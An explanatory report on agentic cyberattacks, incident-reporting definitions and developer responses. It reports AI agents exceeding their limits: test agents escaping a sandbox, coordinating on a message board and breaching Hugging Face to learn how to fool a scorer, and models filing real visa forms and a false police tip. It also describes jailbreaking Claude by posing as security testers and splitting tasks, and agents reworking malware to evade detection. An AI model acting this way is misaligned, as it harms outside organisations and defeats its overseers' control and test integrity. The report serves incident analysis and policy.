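# Agentic Cyberattacks: Offensive Testing of AI Models, Release Decisions and Incident Reporting

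## What is an agentic cyberattack?

An agentic cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, whether or not a person ordered the attack. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model only produces text. Software called scaffolding, or a harness, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results as text, and repeats this until the model finishes or someone stops it. Larger set-ups run several agents at once and use additional software to pass work between them.

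Attackers automated parts of their work long before language models existed. Self-copying programs called worms were spreading across the early internet in the 1980s. But a worm only follows the instructions its author wrote, so it stops at any obstacle the author did not foresee. An agent can read the error message and try something else. This makes it more useful to an attacker, but it also means that whoever starts it does not know in advance exactly what it will do.

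### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists mostly describe intrusions in terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE groups the methods by tactic, which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* describes as the attacker's goal at a given moment. The tactics correspond roughly to the stages of an attack.

Suppose the target is a company with a website, a few hundred employees and a customer database. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works at the company. The attacker then makes preparations, such as renting servers to attack from. The next stage is initial access, when the attacker gains a first foothold inside the company's systems. This might happen through an unpatched flaw in the web server, a stolen password or an employee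 who opens a malicious file.

The first machine rarely holds the database, so most of the work is still ahead. The attacker arranges to keep access if the machine restarts (persistence), tries to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation), hides from the company's monitoring, and hunts for passwords and access keys. The attacker uses them to log in to a second machine, and from there to a third (lateral movement), repeating much of the cycle on each one. Once the attacker reaches the database, they gather the records and send them out of the network (exfiltration). Some attackers also do damage, for example by encrypting the company's files and demanding a ransom.

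Almost every stage of a cyberattack calls for judgement. Someone has to guess which of the four hundred open services found in a scan are worth an hour's effort, or decide whether to try a stolen password on the mail system after it fails on another server. Ordinary hacking tools have long handled individual steps, but a person read the output and picked the next tool. In an agentic attack, an AI model does both. The person, if there is one, supplies a goal and perhaps a target, and may or may not check on progress.

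An attack can use AI without being agentic. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers, which run industrial machinery, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). By that account, a model wrote the scripts, but there is no indication that a model chose the targets. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a person might approve every tenth command or only the last one. A victim who sees only its own logs may have trouble telling these cases apart.

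Speed is the other practical difference. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Who gave the order?

A headline about AI and hacking may refer to any of three quite different events.

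One is misuse, in which a person, such as a criminal or someone working for a government, deliberately directs a model to attack. It is still misuse if the person starts the attack and leaves nearly every decision to the agent. Jailbreaking, which means writing a prompt that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse to do, is also misuse because the person is trying to make the model misbehave.

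Another is a control incident, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to. The term comes from guidance that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026, which calls it a "super intelligence control incident". President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, as lawyers note in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. A "super intelligence agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, whatever its capabilities.

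Under the definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the agent must take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to fix the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The word most naturally applies to the particular act rather than the overall goal. If an operator tells an agent to break into a dummy server and it breaks into a real one instead, that act is uninstructed, even though the assignment was to break in. The operator's limits may be implicit, so a developer need not have written down "do not attack anyone else". The event counts whether or not it affects anybody outside the operator's organisation, and whether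 it happens in development, testing or ordinary use. It is less clear how serious an action must be to count as significant, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

A few days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely in a press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Its examples were agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data where it should not go, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. The joint definition is the better guide because it plainly covers an agent that evaded its monitors inside a laboratory and affected nothing else, which the NSA's wording, taken literally, might exclude.

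Control incidents need not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that was asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model left the practice environment, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

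The remaining event is an ordinary breach in which the victim is an AI company. For example, someone steals an employee's password and copies customer records or the parameters of an unreleased model. The company's own models need not be involved. American officials started with a similar view of AI incidents, in which the AI system was what needed protecting. SecurityWeek reported on an exercise that CISA ran with more than 50 experts from government and industry. The incidents in it jeopardised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enabled, or of the information stored on them.

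### Source and target

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as one in which the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or its information is the target. The categories overlap because a single event can have both a source and a target. When OpenAI's agents, under test in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. A cybersecurity incident can also lead to misuse. For example, a thief who copies a model's parameters in an ordinary breach could strip out its safeguards and use it to attack somebody else.

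Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents may overlap more than the contrast between source and target suggests. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote for comparison, covers violations of security and acceptable use policies as well as events that jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority. An agent that gets round access controls on its own developer's network has arguably violated such policies, even if there is no outside victim. Still, many control incidents would fall outside the cyber domain. The agencies' examples are agents that move physical machinery or carry out financial transactions without authorisation.

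In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its operator. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, even though the operator never wanted them, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They classify the actions of a deliberately backdoored model (one trained to misbehave on a hidden signal) the same way. In this report's terms, prompt injection is an outsider's misuse of someone else's agent rather than a loss of control.

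In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot for organisations that may become victims. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the complaint is partly fair, because a company whose data has been stolen needs much the same emergency response whether an outsider hijacked the agent or the agent acted on its own. The separation still seems right for learning what went wrong. Injection calls for better defences against hostile text, while an uninstructed attack raises questions about how the developer trained and contained the model. Some cases will be mixed, such as when an agent receives a hidden instruction to open one file and then goes far beyond it. The agencies' phrase "primary cause" leaves some room for these cases but gives little help in classifying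 them. Investigators can apply the distinction only after they have reconstructed what the agent read before it acted.

NIST may group events differently when it updates its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans this update and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would again put misuse and control incidents together.

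Whether a person ordered the attack matters much more for liability on the attacker's side than for the victim's duties. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that British and European data protection law defines a personal data breach by the security failure and its consequences, and has never required a human perpetrator. A company that loses personal data to an agent therefore has the same duties as one that loses it to a human attacker. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, by contrast, makes unauthorised access an offence when a person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. The firm considers it untested how these requirements apply to someone whose agent attacked a system without being asked.

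### Near misses

The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, a model may be tested in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. If an engineer discovers that the sandbox has had an open route to the internet for a week, and confirms from the logs that no agent used it, that would presumably be a near miss.

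Other definitions classify incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused real-world harm or could have, and calls it a "near miss" if it caused none. An agent that escapes its sandbox and harms no one is therefore a near miss under that scheme but a full control incident under the federal definition. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party, so something like half of the list could change category depending on the definition.

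Whether near misses belong in formal reports is also disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, argues that many near misses will not meet the threshold for formal reporting and that voluntary information-sharing generally suits them better. Its members would have to file the reports, so its view calls for some caution, but a regulator that receives every false alarm will probably struggle to find the serious ones. Voluntary channels are hard to judge from outside. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning non-profit, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used.

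### Who tests, and who hears about it afterwards

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. The developers and several outside bodies test these models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that evaluates advanced models, including their ability to attack computer systems. METR is an American research non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own.

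The American counterpart to AISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it stayed within NIST but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though many documents from earlier in 2026 use the older initials. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

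The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and receives developers' reports of serious incidents. The California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, receives reports of critical safety incidents under California's frontier AI law.

An evaluation estimates what a model could do, ideally before release, while an incident report records what a model did. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines an incident report as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred.

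Tests and incident reports help to fill each other's gaps. A test covers only what the testers thought to try, usually on a simulated network, and it may be a poor guide to how the model would perform against a real company with real defenders. Hoefer argues that a body of reports on real events would show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and would give evaluators actual behaviour to test for. But reports cover only what somebody noticed. In another episode that Hoefer describes, a model at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. A regulator who receives no reports for months therefore cannot tell whether agents are behaving or whether nobody is looking. Test results can help. If a model breaks out of test environments easily and its developer has never reported an incident, the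 regulator has reason to examine the developer's monitoring.

Testing and incident reporting are also connected more directly, because if containment fails during a test, the same event is both a test result and something to report. HSF Kramer describes the evaluation of capable models as "a risk-bearing activity", because a developer that wants to know how well a model can attack has to let it try, sometimes with its usual safeguards switched off. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guidance asks developers to send voluntary accounts of control incidents and near misses to two federal centres. One of them, CAISSI, also evaluates models, so it may learn of a containment failure both as an evaluator and as a recipient of incident reports.

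## How have criminals and states used AI agents, and how have developers responded?

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and published an account in November. Anthropic called the attack the first documented large-scale one to run mostly without human intervention. People have argued about the case since, partly because outsiders can check little of it.

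Criminals had used Anthropic's models before the GTG-1002 operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes, among other cases, how a large extortion operation used Claude Code and how a criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware. People had stayed closely involved in the earlier intrusions, whereas the GTG-1002 operators left far more to the model.

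### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group went after roughly 30 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. (The opening of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* has at least 30 organisations breached, which is more than Anthropic claimed.)

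The operators built a framework to coordinate several agents. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use. To get past Claude's refusal training, the operators posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Splitting up the attack also helped them avoid refusals, because each job looked harmless on its own.

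In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

That figure is a rough estimate, which Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests without publishing the calculation. It also seems to leave out the building of the framework, which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took the most human effort. Any such percentage also depends on how one weighs a thousand quick scans against a single decision about whom to attack. Klein's other estimate, that the operation would have needed about ten people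 without the model, is easier to interpret.

Claude's output was also unreliable. It often overstated findings and sometimes contained fabrications. It included passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the results, which slowed them down. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

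Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated monitoring system raised an alert, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also took steps to share technical details with partners, including other AI developers. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic's report does not name the victims or the authorities.

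### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security three reasons for the attribution. The network the attackers used to hide their location contained technical evidence pointing to China, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays off. The working hours are weak evidence on their own because a careful impostor could fake them. The network evidence may be much stronger, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

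Other researchers questioned whether the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. One of them, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic sells the product involved and argues in its report that Claude is crucial for defence. This is a reason to seek corroboration, but it doesn't show that the account is false. The announcement was also fairly risky as marketing, because it disclosed that a state had used Anthropic's product to break into government agencies.

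Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces an attacker leaves behind, such as the internet addresses of its servers or the fingerprints of its malicious files. Defenders search their logs for these traces, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them an organisation cannot tell whether the same group attacked it too. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products already detect them.

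Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of the complaint, since those partners could look for the group. But private sharing doesn't help a chemical company without such an agreement or let the public check the story.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually accelerated and how often people had to step in. The answers would help show how much the attackers gained from using Claude. It may have been just a convenient way to start ordinary scanning tools in sequence, with those tools performing most of the attack, or it may have worked more like a member of staff, choosing sensibly among the results and adapting when something failed. Anthropic's account supports the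 second reading, but the company published no prompts or logs that would let others judge for themselves.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude, an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham thought they simply used the best technology available. Later cases fit his explanation better, because several other groups with no obvious wish for publicity also used Claude.

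The doubts remain because no victim or government has publicly confirmed how much of the campaign Claude carried out. Graham testified under oath, which made lying riskier, but his account also came from Anthropic. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign happened and that agents did much of the routine work, but Anthropic is the only source for their exact share and for the link to the Chinese state.

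### What attackers did next

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the next large set of cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. The most troubling is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also took over hotels' guest Wi-Fi through the companies that run it, and used it to send malicious software to selected guests.

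Defenders usually respond to new malware by writing a signature, a description that lets security products recognise it. The attacker then has to spend time and money writing something new. GTG-20006 automated this work. Its agents monitored whether security products had flagged the malware. When one had, the agents found the part that triggered detection, changed it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until no product detected it. The finished version then went onto disposable servers for use against the next victim. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions.

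If that loop works reliably, a signature may be out of date soon after a security company issues it. Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory", and it gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The operation as a whole was not fully autonomous, since a person made each targeting decision.

This case has better outside support than GTG-1002. In July 2026, before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks and attributed them to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft observed the group using AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations. Some details also match closely. For example, Anthropic lists Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found an implant disguised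 as a "Cloud Sync Service".

Microsoft's account confirms Anthropic's only to a limited extent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts are not fully independent, and it does not describe agents rebuilding malware on their own. It does report that the group was changing its main implant rapidly. It also found a password-stealing script with comments that discussed Microsoft's detection signatures and how to avoid them, and it thought the tidy comments might be a sign of AI-generated code. These findings are consistent with the loop Anthropic describes, but a diligent human programmer with an AI assistant could have left similar traces.

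Criminals used agents in much the same way, mostly to work faster. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer token (a digital key that stands in for a password) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third case, attackers spent about 34 hours stealing some 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

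One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, used agents to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, though models had a record of overstating their discoveries.

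Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case supports this best, and the Russian group's supports it least because the group was presumably skilled before it had any AI. Anthropic also picked these cases because they were the most notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. It studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, though this sample too contains only people it caught. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches.

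Attackers have also used other developers' models. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at several stages of their attacks. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which represents OpenAI, Google and four other companies. He also mentioned malware, first seen in autumn 2025, that calls a general-purpose model during an attack to write malicious functions as needed. The malware's code could differ on each machine, which would make it harder to write a signature that detects it.

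Even in the most automated cases, people chose targets, reviewed results and worked out how to profit from what they had stolen. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious compromises it found, a human directed every step.

### What developers do when they find an attacker

Developers start by monitoring the traffic from accounts on their own services. When someone uses Claude through Anthropic's service, the requests run on computers that Anthropic controls, so it can look for signs of an attack. Its tools include classifiers, which are models trained to flag suspicious requests, and YARA rules, which are pattern-matching rules that security analysts have long used to recognise malware. Human investigators then interpret the alerts.

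Detecting misuse is hard because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone paid to test a company's defences. GTG-1002 made it harder by spreading its work across many accounts, so investigators had to combine the pieces before they could see an attack. Two weeks was perhaps a reasonable time for that, but a breach can take three hours. In such fast cases, detection mostly limits how many more victims the attacker reaches and does little for the first.

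The developer then bans the accounts. A ban can stop an operation midway, but the attacker may come back under another name or on somebody else's account. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used the keys to run further attacks, in one instance for about three weeks. An AI key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the usage billed to the customer. A thief with a stolen key uses the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the company that owns the key. The French activist used stolen keys for the whole of a month-long campaign.

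The next step is to notify victims. A developer's records may show which networks an agent entered and what it took, perhaps before the victim has noticed anything. Anthropic also informs the authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so the company decides whom to tell and how quickly.

The developer may also publish indicators of compromise. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002, but its September 2026 report listed malware names, internet addresses and domains for several groups. This partly addresses Beaumont's complaint, at least for the newer cases. Attackers also read these reports and can abandon whatever is listed, which is a fair reason to delay publication during an investigation but a weaker reason never to publish.

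Sharing threat information between developers matters because an attacker banned by one company can move to another. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic gave indicators from the GTG-1002 case to other leading labs with which it had threat-sharing agreements, so that they could look for similar activity on their own services. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have also signed its information-sharing agreement. The members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so a banned attacker could still turn to their models.

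The agreement is voluntary. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give an agency might become public. These worries are plausible because a company's lawyers often advise silence when the rules are unclear. They also suit an industry that would like to keep the arrangement voluntary.

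Anthropic presents the other steps as company policy too. It describes publishing its reports as a responsibility it has taken on, and its account of GTG-1002 does not suggest that any law required it to investigate, warn victims or share indicators. Some laws now require developers to report certain events to a regulator, but that duty is separate from looking for misuse. A developer that searched less thoroughly would find less misuse and have fewer embarrassing cases to publish. Anthropic's long list of incidents is therefore poor evidence that its models are misused more than other companies' models.

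### Where account monitoring stops

Developers can monitor requests, ban accounts and tell victims what happened only when the attacker uses their service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer can do none of these things. Users can also retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap is similar in real attacks, which is less certain, attackers blocked by a closed model's safeguards can get similar ability without them about half a year later. The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report did not need the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, so a model some months behind the frontier may already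 be good enough for much of this work.

Frameworks have also become easier to get. In 2025, the framework was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 operation. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that publicly available packages such as PentAGI reproduce much of that framework, and that several of the groups it investigated had used them.

In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

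Meserole blames part of the problem on distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, and its makers may then release it publicly. His members also have a commercial reason to object, because distillation lets rivals copy expensive work cheaply. Stopping it might widen the gap in future, but would not affect the models people have already downloaded.

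Matias and Zhang argue instead that if the original developer cannot see incidents, reporting should extend along the whole deployment supply chain. That could include companies that host open models or build agents on them. It would help with careless businesses and with criminals who rent a hosted model, but someone running a model on their own computer will not file a report.

### Can anything reach these attackers?

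One proposal would have companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities, as banks do. The strongest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many attackers would have to rent it. A provider that knew its customers could refuse some attackers and help the police find others. Some attackers have already used rented machines. For example, the ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the Android apps used ten rented from Amazon.

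But the same attackers have already found ways round such checks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report, defeated the identity checks on financial exchanges and marketplaces and automated the creation of verified accounts there. It also lured people to imitation websites, let them complete a genuine identity check through its own relay, and then took over the verified session. Someone with a stolen cloud account would not face a new check, and a government can buy its own machines. Customer checks would probably deter amateurs and give investigators better leads, but they would do little to stop an intelligence service and would require many innocent customers to hand over identity documents.

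Agent identification is less promising against deliberate attackers. An agent would carry a credential, perhaps a cryptographic signature, identifying its operator to every website it visits. Honest operators would use the credential, so websites could treat automated traffic without one with more suspicion. Attackers would not use it, however, and those in these cases already disguise their automated traffic. GTG-50020 routed traffic through household internet connections and used browsers designed to avoid recognition, and the Changsha group had ways to get around the tests that websites use to block bots. Identification would be more useful when an agent causes harm without anyone ordering it to, since the victim could quickly find out whom to contact.

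The third proposal is to give defenders the strongest models first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get equivalent tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both do this for selected security teams. One advantage over the other two proposals is that a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses and wherever it runs. AISI's estimate suggests that defenders might have roughly four to seven months to make these repairs.

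Defenders may not be able to use that time. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, according to Verizon's 2025 figures, organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, with a median repair time of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within a median of five days. A 32-day repair fits well within AISI's window, but nearly half of the flaws in edge devices were not fully repaired. Finding more flaws will not help a small hospital or water company that lacks the staff to install the fixes it already has.

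Patching software also does not stop attackers who log in with valid credentials. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials, and a company can lose its data this way even if it installs every update on the day it appears.

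## What happened when models under test attacked real systems?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, partly by logging in with credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could attack computer systems when they escaped from their sandbox. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

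The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account, and OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it acts). The researchers base their statements about what an agent believed on that text.

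### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible under that rule. OpenAI said in its August technical report that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model.

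About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon have it. A week later, the company said it had never intended to release the model.

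OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. The models also ran without the standing instructions in OpenAI's products and without its review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, made to comply with requests that the normal model would refuse, so both had presumably kept some of their safety training.

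OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents all used the same internal package server, which kept copies of publicly available programs for them to install.

### The warnings before the break-in

Agents had been misusing a package server for about two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

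On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents carried on until their traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. This time, investigators discovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

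Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Its staff repaired the server much as they would after an ordinary intrusion. But the research model had been training during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, and rebuilding the server did not undo anything the model had learned from them.

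### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began. They had found more previously unknown flaws in the package server's software. That evening, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a message on the rebuilt server asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

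OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators described the attack as the work of a single agent, perhaps because they saw it from outside, as a series of about 17,600 recorded actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their findings at length.

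On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. About a fifth of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face until then. Once they learned that the attack worked, more than 90 percent joined in. Some agents assigned jobs to the others. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

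At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs unexpectedly. OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack seems to have shrunk by chance before any defender stopped it. The remaining agents kept taking data until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

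### What the agents wanted and what they took

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks by simply submitting the flags.

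The researchers' explanation is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face's logs record only the agents' actions, while the transcripts also include their stated reasons. The two explanations overlap, though, since the agents did copy benchmark material. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

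The breach went beyond those five datasets. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud services, its internal network and its staff messaging system. An agent briefly changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into production. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

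OpenAI found that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services. The agents also launched much of the attack from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the customer had left open a connection that let anyone on the internet run code in the application. Modal said that its own platform remained secure.

### Who noticed first

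Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not know then whose model was responsible, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

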